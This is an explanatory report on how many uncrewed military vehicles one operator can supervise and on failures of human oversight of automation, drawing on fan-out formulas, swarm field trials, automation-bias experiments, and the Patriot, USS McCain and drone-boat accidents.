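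The Pentagon plans to reorganise for this kind of war. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply uncrewed systems across the US forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability, and that a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress.

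## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The US Air Force's planned fleet of collaborative combat aircraft will need either many operators or operators who can each supervise several aircraft. In 2019 DARPA described the normal ratio for military uncrewed aircraft as at least one operator per vehicle, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. US civil rules similarly bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. But in DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

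Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one operator can handle with acceptable performance. This number depends on the vehicles, the task and what counts as acceptable.

### Neglect time and interaction time

The standard formula for fan-out (FO), from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, combines two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long an operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable state, for instance by giving it a new route.

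With one vehicle, the operator works for IT, has nothing to do for NT, and then has to step in again. Other vehicles can use the idle time. Each of them takes IT, so NT/IT more vehicles fit into the gap. Adding the original vehicle gives:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time, or NT) and then needs 10 seconds of attention (its interaction time, or IT). The operator can attend to six other drones during those 60 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can handle, is seven. A better autopilot that doubled NT to 120 seconds would raise the fan-out to 13, and so would a better display that halved IT to 5 seconds. A pilot steering a first-person-view (FPV) drone into a truck can't look away at all, so NT is zero and the fan-out is 1. In a drone light show, where hundreds of aircraft fly a fixed choreography, NT is about as long as the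 show.

### Adding the waiting

Only a perfect operator could handle all seven drones. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula holds only if vehicles never queue for help, the operator never sits idle while one needs attention, and attention always goes to the right vehicle. People can switch quickly between difficult problems but solve only one at a time, so vehicles do queue. A vehicle may wait even longer if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

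Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT), which covers both queues and failures to notice:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator turns to it, it accounts for 30 seconds instead of 10, and the fan-out drops from seven to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulator. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, an easier one with seven events that required replanning and a harder one with 13. Four groups of three participants each used a different version of the software. One version listed the schedule in a table. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the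 action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

Failures to notice caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Participants left an aircraft circling because they had forgotten to fire, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. In the harder session, waiting cut the calculated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software, with the smallest reduction in the version that did the shooting. The participants who struggled most had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

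With three people per version, the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. They also offer the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. It is also difficult to use for planning because WT depends on how many vehicles the operator already has, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft will probably be too short for eight.

### How busy is too busy?

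Operator utilisation is the share of time an operator spends working on a task, whether perceiving, thinking or pressing buttons. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that performance gets significantly worse when utilisation exceeds 70 percent. In one experiment they cite, participants redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks, and about 12 was the most one person could manage.

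Each drone in the earlier example needs 10 seconds out of every 70, or 14 percent of the operator's time, so seven drones take all of it. Four take 57 percent and five take 71 percent. The 70 percent rule therefore cuts the fan-out from seven to four, or five if slightly exceeding the limit is acceptable, even without counting waiting times.

Queueing theory helps explain why problems start well before utilisation reaches 100 percent. When requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait in a simple queue is IT × u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. With an IT of 10 seconds, the wait is 10 seconds at 50 percent utilisation, 23 seconds at 70 percent and 90 seconds at 90 percent. The wait is somewhat shorter for a small group of vehicles, because a vehicle that is already waiting can't join the queue again, but it still rises steeply as the operator runs out of spare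 time.

The 70 percent figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. Utilisation counts all kinds of work equally, so an operator who spends 60 percent of the time on familiar route changes may cope better than one who spends 50 percent on unfamiliar faults. Very low utilisation is also a problem, because bored operators lose track of what is happening.

### Emergencies and mixed teams

Averages also don't show what happens when emergencies arrive together. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, all seven drones may need help at the same time. If the operator spends 10 seconds on each, the last one waits a minute. An aircraft circling over friendly territory can wait that long, but Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous for an underwater vehicle that has surfaced to communicate.

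The formula also treats all vehicles as identical. For a mixed team, an operator can add up the share of time each vehicle needs, which is IT/(NT + IT). A ground robot that drives alone for 20 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help takes 50 percent of the operator's time, as much as three and a half of the drones. Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to recall what each one was doing and how it behaves. In a computer model, Nehme and Cummings found that a mixed team can still do better than a uniform one if it leaves the operator less busy and the operator divides attention sensibly.

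Even a correct fan-out estimate may not be the best number of vehicles to send. Nehme and Cummings describe earlier work that chose the team size by cost instead. A team with too few aircraft misses targets. Adding too many raises operating costs and overloads the operator, who then also misses targets.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA's OFFSET programme tried to escape these limits by having the operator command groups of robots. It planned for swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots in cities, and held six field exercises at US military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots were commercial models that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each, and the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

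The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and had no direct view of the robots. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, which the commander then triggered. If something unforeseen happened, the commander could order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and software would choose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes. In an account by Oregon State University, where she works, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

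When one order directs a group of robots, the fan-out formula counts groups instead of individual robots. If an order sends 20 robots to survey a street, interaction time (IT) is the time spent on that one order, and an operator who can manage five such groups has 100 robots in use. But when a robot gets stuck and the operator has to deal with it, IT applies to that robot alone.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots, but some of the robots they counted were simulated. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real robots and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated ones. Over the two-hour shift the commander used 103 robots, at least 12 of them simulated, though not all at the same time. The next day, one commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at once. The largest real swarm, 140 robots on 18 November, had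 two commanders and suffered repeated network failures. The evidence that one person can direct several dozen real robots is good, but the evidence for a hundred relies on simulated ones.

### How hard did the commanders work?

The researchers collected workload data during 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The researchers also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

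Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) reached the overload threshold. That is roughly half an hour in 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts, but the overload came in bursts. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16 percent of the scores were in the overload range. The longest unbroken stretch lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the commander was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing. For military use, the 3 percent average understates the risk, because overload is likely to come when equipment fails or plans change, which is when the operator is needed most.

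Both commanders found selecting robots one by one especially tiring. They had to do this in some shifts because the software didn't distinguish real robots from simulated ones when assigning tasks, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people near the launch area. One commander said they were "flying blind" when they gave orders using position reports that were at least half a minute late.

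The scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average for visual workload, which was probably one of the largest components. The noise meter kept failing. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the work look more physically demanding than it was. The software had learned from a laboratory task in which a person supervised one aircraft. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so soldiers with a few days' training would probably reach overload sooner.

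### Newer experiments

Losses and reinforcements change the size of a swarm during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect people. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying in a flock. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

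When the flock shrank by two drones, participants tended to report a workload at least as high as when it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they tended to report a workload no higher than when it had been the larger size all along. This difference disappeared when the flock changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, taking a few vehicles away from an overloaded operator may bring less immediate relief than a planner expects. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the participants watched short clips and did not command any drones. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all tasks, interfaces and kinds of swarm.

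Other researchers are trying to shorten the interaction itself. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and software plans a mission for one to five drones. The software then returns the locations of any incidents with supporting camera pictures. The operator can also estimate how long the mission will take with different numbers of drones. Giving orders this way takes less work, but the operator still has to look at the pictures.

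### The people behind the vehicles

Fan-out counts vehicles per operator, which can be very different from vehicles per person employed. To keep one Reaper in the air all week, an air force must staff a pilot's seat and a sensor operator's seat for 168 hours. If each person spends 40 hours a week at the controls, filling those two seats takes more than eight people, not counting the runway crew, mechanics and intelligence staff. In 2007, Nehme and Cummings were already describing a shortage of operators for the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor.

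The OFFSET swarms also had helpers, who at Fort Campbell laid out the robots, changed batteries and watched for safety hazards. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of five large field experiments under the programme, lists a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a "health engineer" who monitors the robots and the network, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander follows events while the operator gives the swarm its orders and can ask the health engineer to deal with individual robots. Although one person controls the swarm through the interface, counting only that person understates the staff involved.

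Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submarine officers, argue that the one-operator-per-vehicle model borrowed from armed aircraft will not scale undersea, because every additional sailor aboard a submarine needs food, a bunk and oxygen. They modelled a future attack submarine that launches several underwater vehicles. With four crews aboard and one crew needed for each active vehicle, eight vehicles could scan the same 240 miles of seabed a day as three, because nobody was free to run the other five. The officers then modelled higher ratios of vehicles to crews.

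| Control | Vehicles per operator (assumed) | Type of mission | Scanned in 24 hours by eight vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1 | Using weapons | 240 miles with four crews |
| On the loop | 3 | Coordinated search, tracking an enemy | 659 miles with four crews |
| Out of the loop | 18 | Work without weapons, such as seabed surveys | 659 miles with two crews |

Increasing the number of vehicles per operator from one to three produces the entire gain in distance. Raising it further to 18 saves two crews, which matters a good deal aboard a submarine. But Landreth and Pfau calculated these gains by assuming ratios of 3 and 18, so their results are not evidence that operators can manage that many vehicles. They call the ratio of 3 an approximation that experiments might raise considerably.

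Fan-out also means something slightly different underwater. An aircraft has a long neglect time if its software is good, but an operator has to neglect an underwater vehicle for hours because messages can't get through. If the vehicle gets caught in a net ten minutes after a report, the operator may not know until the next report is overdue. More vehicles also need more repairs, and Landreth and Pfau want sailors aboard who can replace circuit cards and sensors while other vehicles are out.

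### Moving vehicles and judging targets

The higher numbers in this research are mostly for supervising movement, which includes where vehicles go, whether they are stuck, and which area they search next. Software can do much of this alone for long periods, and a mistake often only wastes time or loses a vehicle. Deciding whether an object is a lawful target takes longer, and a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops.

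If each aircraft reports a possible target every ten minutes, and an operator needs four minutes to study the video and look for civilians nearby, each aircraft takes 40 percent of the operator's time. Two aircraft take 80 percent, not counting other work such as changing routes. If the operator spends only 20 seconds on each target, 21 aircraft fit under the 70 percent limit, but this calculation doesn't establish whether 20 seconds is enough. An air force could report the increase from two aircraft to 21 as a tenfold gain in efficiency, although most of the gain came from operators looking less carefully.

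Letting a system act unless the operator vetoes it has a similar problem. In the experiment with four simulated aircraft, the version that fired unless vetoed did best on several measures but also led to more mistaken attacks on friendly targets. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, further weakens this safeguard.

OFFSET largely avoided the problem of identification. Printed markers, which a robot's camera read much like barcodes, stood for civilians, enemies and bombs, and software looked up what each marker meant. DARPA used markers so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarms larger. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition may make more errors and give the commander more work. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it wasn't very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network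 could carry little data. Robots inside buildings were out of contact altogether. An operator who had to confirm targets by eye would therefore have had little usable video.

Landreth and Pfau limit each operator to one vehicle for weapons use, even in the version of their model that allows 18 for other work. The Air Force's rule that a human must authorise each shot by a collaborative combat aircraft also limits how many of these aircraft one pilot can use in an attack, however well the aircraft fly themselves. Ukraine's Hornet crews avoid this limit because software picks the individual target.

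## What goes wrong when people supervise automation?

An operator's veto helps only if the operator notices a mistake, understands it and acts in time. Accident investigators and psychologists have found four common reasons why this doesn't happen. Operators accept a wrong answer because the machine is usually right (automation bias). Their attention fades when nothing happens for hours (loss of vigilance). They are wrong about what the system is doing or who controls it (mode confusion). They have to take control suddenly after losing track of events (late takeover). A single accident can involve several of these.

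### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. It also causes errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a sonar operator overlooks a mine that the software didn't mark.

Careful people make these errors too. Suppose software labels 200 images a day for an analyst and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The analyst sees about one wrong label per working week, and all the other checks confirm the software's labels. Checking less carefully saves time and rarely causes visible harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make significantly more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its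 accuracy varies.

Better software can therefore weaken the human check and still be worth having. If software makes ten errors in 1,000 images and the analyst catches eight, two reach the commander. If improved software makes one error in 1,000 images but the analyst now catches 30 percent of errors, an average of 0.7 reach the commander. The danger is that planners will keep assuming that the analyst catches 80 percent of errors.

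### A minute to question a Patriot

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system could carry out much of an engagement by itself, so the crew's main job was to stop mistaken ones.

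The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system sent the aircraft a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot's crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired. After an inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had limited information about the aircraft around them.

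According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) puts the time for vetoing a computer solution at 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither leaves a crew much time to investigate a target it can't see.

In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the launchers to be readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in an automatic firing mode, so readying them was enough to start the attack. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error,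 and the units' habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it easier for the error to become an attack.

False alarms were especially dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to a 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Software that mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile classifies 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly. In that campaign, it would still give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that knows only the 99.99 percent figure will trust a warning far too much.

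The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Training matters because a crew can't question a classification without knowing how the computer makes it and when it tends to fail. Puscas reports that a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from experience with such weapons that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Useful training would include false tracks and broken identification equipment, so that the crew practises refusing to fire as well as firing.

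### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation more than its performance justifies, and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would help. Approving every target the software suggests is an example of misuse, and switching off a useful collision alarm after a few false warnings is an example of disuse. Warning operators in general terms not to trust the machine may reduce misuse but increase disuse. Operators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system works in the situation at hand.

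After an accident, it isn't always clear whether people trusted the automation too much or too little. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying 290 people, for an attacking fighter and shot it down. Puscas attributes the error partly to a confusing display and partly to too much trust in Aegis, the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite the same case as an example of too little trust, because in their account Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output.

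Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave the airliner's altitude as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to see the trend. A display that showed the direction of change might have corrected this misreading, whereas telling the crew to trust Aegis more, or to trust it less, would not have.

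### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with some features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

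In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and were told that this adviser had either been tested extensively or was still in testing. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

People with a little background in AI (a combination of knowledge, experience and familiarity) switched most often after AI advice, at an estimated rate of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. Participants switched more often for a well-tested human than for a well-tested algorithm, but they switched more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

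Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The curve measures how much people relied on AI, which only partly reflects automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Only 25 participants got the top score on the knowledge scale by answering both questions about AI correctly.

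Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

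The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. This is encouraging for training, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The cadets were American volunteers who received course credit in 2025, and the civilians came from nine countries in 2022. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77 percent correct against the civilians' 52 percent, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

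The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians), and infers that whatever reduces over-trust doesn't reduce under-trust. The figures support this less well than they seem to. The civilian total of 1,592 trials is about what all the easy rounds with an AI adviser would produce (702 people times five rounds times four of the nine conditions is 1,560). Roughly half of those, or 800, would have had correct advice, yet the paper counts 718 rejections. These almost certainly include many people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

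### Showing the software's reasons

Operators may trust software wrongly because they can't see how it reached its answer, so displaying its reasoning might help. Mercado and colleagues tested this idea in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). In their simulation, 30 participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, software recommended a main plan and a backup. The backup was better in three of every eight missions, because the software lacked information that the operator had.

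The researchers compared three versions of the display. The first showed only the plans, the second added the reasons for them, and the third also showed how uncertain the predicted results were. The more the display showed, the more often operators accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. They also trusted the software more, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. An operator deciding which boat to send to inspect a ship would benefit from knowing that the software chose the fastest boat but had uncertain information about its fuel.

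The result is promising for planning, but the frequent errors made the test easier by giving operators good reason to keep reading the explanations. The main plan failed in three of eight missions, and operators may stop reading if the software fails only once a month. Puscas cites newer evidence, collected by the US National Academies, that also links information about uncertainty to better performance, including when people take over from the system.

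She is more cautious about putting such explanations in weapons. A persuasive explanation can make operators trust a wrong answer more, and reading it takes time they may not have in combat. Many displays that explain machine learning make sense mainly to specialists. Even a simple number can be hard to use. If software gives an 87 percent probability that an object is a legitimate target, the operator still has to decide whether that is high enough and what else the object might be.

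An operator also needs to know how well the software's percentages have matched actual results. If it gives 100 objects a score of 87 percent, about 13 should turn out not to be targets. But the scores may be less accurate in a city or season that the developers didn't test, and the screen can still show 87 percent. A more useful display might show that the object is partly hidden and that a school bus has a similar outline, so the operator has something to check.

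### Watching for something that rarely happens

Loss of vigilance is a failure to keep noticing rare events during a long watch. It can happen even when the operator distrusts the machine. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed signs of submarines. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second.

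Supervising an autonomous vehicle can resemble Mackworth's test, but missing the double step has more serious consequences. Puscas concludes that people cannot reasonably be expected to stay constantly alert in supervisory roles. Choosing people who are better at it helps a little, but error rates rise with time even among selected and trained operators. A commander who assigns somebody to watch a screen all night may therefore not get effective supervision for the whole night.

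Designers can give operators more to do. British defence researchers have suggested asking operators to search for particular objects or examine boundaries and anomalies, and some systems could send messages that prompt a status check. Mica Endsley, one of the experts Puscas interviewed, argues that the tasks must be meaningful. Pressing a button every ten minutes shows only that an operator is awake, while choosing where a camera should search next requires some understanding of the scene.

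Another method comes from airport security, where software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray scan. This keeps screeners searching and measures how much they miss. A surveillance unit could do something similar with recorded video. Inserting fake targets into a live weapon's display would be much riskier, because an operator might fire at one.

Operators need a minimum workload as well as the rule-of-thumb maximum of 70 percent. Giving an underused operator more vehicles can keep them alert, but it leaves less time for an emergency. Shorter watches avoid that tradeoff. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented most of the decline in performance, though this requires about twice as many people.

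### Who has the steering?

In mode confusion, an operator gives a reasonable command for the mode they think is active and gets the wrong result. On 21 August 2017, as the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain overtook the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, its helmsman turned a wheel that no longer controlled the rudder and concluded that the steering had failed. The ships' collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

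No software was navigating the ship. The crew steered it and set its speed from touchscreens, which could pass control of the rudder and engines from one console to another. The accident developed in a few minutes:

1. The helmsman was having difficulty managing course and speed together, so the captain ordered the crew to move thrust control to the neighbouring console, the lee helm.
2. While moving the thrust, the crew unintentionally moved the steering as well.
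3. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The ship began turning left, towards the tanker's path.
4. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the sailor at the lee helm reduced power only on the left side. The right propeller pushed the ship further into the turn.
5. Sailors in a compartment near the stern took over the steering and briefly turned the rudder to the left.
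6. The ships collided at 5.24 in the morning.

The steering worked throughout. The NTSB's summary of its findings, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, explains that the crew had the system in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard and let one console take control without the other's agreement. The crew then spent crucial minutes responding to a steering failure that hadn't occurred, and some of their responses made the turn worse.

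The NTSB gave the probable cause of the collision as poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The bridge team's loss of awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedure and the use of the backup manual mode contributed. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, a shipping-industry article, blames the touchscreens in its headline, but the investigators found only that their design made the crew's errors more likely. Several sailors on watch had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls, and their training had not made up for the difference, according to an investigation report quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

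The timing also mattered. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the Navy's summary of lessons from the accident, lists the decision to transfer thrust control in a congested waterway among the failures. Reorganising the controls was meant to reduce the helmsman's workload, but it temporarily increased the whole team's. If the crew had made the same mistake an hour earlier in open water, it might not have led to a collision.

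In August 2019 the Navy said it would replace the touchscreen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones from summer 2020, Professional Mariner reports. With physical throttles, a sailor can see and feel when one lever is forward and the other back, which addresses the mismatch between the propellers. But the levers don't necessarily show which console controls the rudder, so the crew also needs a clear indication of who has control and a transfer procedure in which both sides confirm the change. Both are more important when an automatic system can also override the operator.

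### Taking over too late

To take over a vehicle, an operator needs to understand its situation as well as have the controls. Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator who has been watching another vehicle may see a boat's position at once but need longer to work out that its course crosses a ferry's. If this takes 10 seconds, a boat moving at 30 knots travels about 150 metres in that time.

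Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and to take over successfully as a system becomes more capable and reliable. Supervisors also lose manual skill because they rarely use it, and the situations that good software can't handle are likely to be difficult for a person too. Studies of self-driving cars suggest that levels between partial and high automation are particularly dangerous, because drivers crash when they think the car is handling more than it is.

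An uncrewed vehicle can quickly get beyond the control of the people supervising it, as happened in a US Navy test off California in July 2025. A drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from two competing manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, and Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. A system for supervising several boats needs to give the others a safe default, such as stopping or keeping clear, while people deal with the one that has failed.

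Some weeks earlier, on 23 June, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it out of harbour. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers recovered him. A Navy spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that the boat had capsized. In an extract from her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), Katrina Manson writes that the drone boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off for the tow. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the acceleration to an inadvertent command that turned the engine on.

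If those accounts are right, the captain was relying on a mode that somebody else could change remotely, and he had no useful way to take over, however alert he was. A physical switch that disconnects the engine during towing would protect him better than a status light on a distant operator's screen.

The causes of both accidents are less certain than those of the McCain collision. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the accidents resulted from a combination of human error and software failures, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris says it stands behind its product, and the pause alone doesn't show that its software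 was at fault.

The US Coast Guard investigated another accident, in which an autonomous vessel in test mode struck a rowing boat. Its recommendations, reported in Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, include reviewing operators' training and considering a minimum number of observers, especially when a test requires reduced safety features. These measures are sensible because an observer on the water can see a rower whom the remote operator's camera misses. The observer also needs authority to stop the vessel, because a warning passed through two other people may arrive after the collision.

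Operators can prepare for takeovers by practising them at unexpected moments, and can keep their skills by doing some of the work manually. Puscas suggests introducing autonomous functions gradually, which gives people time to learn how the system behaves and when to return to manual control. Designers can also have the system alert the operator earlier. If a boat's software detects that its camera picture is deteriorating, it can slow the boat and call for a takeover before other vessels disappear from view. These measures give up some of the speed and savings that made automation attractive.

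### Why a better screen is not enough

Some engineers think that proper interface design can make technical and tactical complexity manageable. According to Puscas, many specialists reject this because a simpler display may only hide the complexity from its users. The Patriot crew's screen reduced the Tornado's speed, path and missing radio reply to the symbol for an incoming missile. The symbol was very easy to read, but the crew couldn't tell from it that a friendly aircraft with a broken radio could produce the same one.

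Giving the crew every available detail would overwhelm them. Puscas instead wants operators to understand, before they use a weapon, what it can do, where it fails and how its behaviour may change. The last requirement is hard to meet if the software keeps learning in service, because operators may have trained on a version that behaved differently. Each significant change would then require new training, which an air force that updates its software every month may find harder to deliver than the updates.

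Institutions can also cause the overreliance on automation that they expect operators to prevent. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure is obeying an instruction rather than showing a personal bias, and redesigning the display won't change that instruction.

Puscas still considers interfaces essential, because operators need them to monitor a weapon and intervene when circumstances change. But she treats them as one form of control alongside limits on what a weapon may target and where it may operate. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have kept the Patriot's computer from classifying the Tornado as one, and then the crew would not have needed to catch the mistake within a minute.

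## When should the machine be able to overrule the operator?

The Patriot crews had to stop a computer that was wrong. In other accidents, the operator makes a mistake or loses consciousness, and a computer could prevent the crash by limiting the operator's commands or taking over. Designers and commanders limit operators in four main ways.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who sets it | Who can lift it |
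|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on inputs | An F-16's flight computer holds a turn to about 9 g, however hard the pilot pulls | The designers and the air force's engineers | Nobody in normal flight; the pilot has a switch for escaping a deep stall |
| Automatic takeover in an emergency | Software pulls a diving fighter away from the ground | The designers and the air force | The pilot, by overriding the recovery |
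| Area or action barred in advance | A maximum depth for a submarine, or a boundary on a drone boat's chart | Commanders, on engineers' advice | The commander who set it |
| Second person or higher authority | The American rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon | Senior commanders or the government | Only the level that made the rule |

Envelope protection means automatic limits that keep a vehicle within a safe speed, attitude, depth or area, even against the operator's input. It is easiest to build where a computer already relays the operator's commands to the controls. The F-16 is unstable by design, so its computer has to adjust the control surfaces constantly, and the pilot's stick only sends electrical signals to that computer, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Limiting those signals takes only a little more software.

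A crew can easily bypass some limits, as on the John S. McCain, where choosing backup manual mode was enough. A rule that requires a second person's consent is harder to bypass, but it takes longer to follow. The delay hardly matters when a crew is moving a warhead, but a pilot four seconds from the ground can't wait for a colleague.

### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

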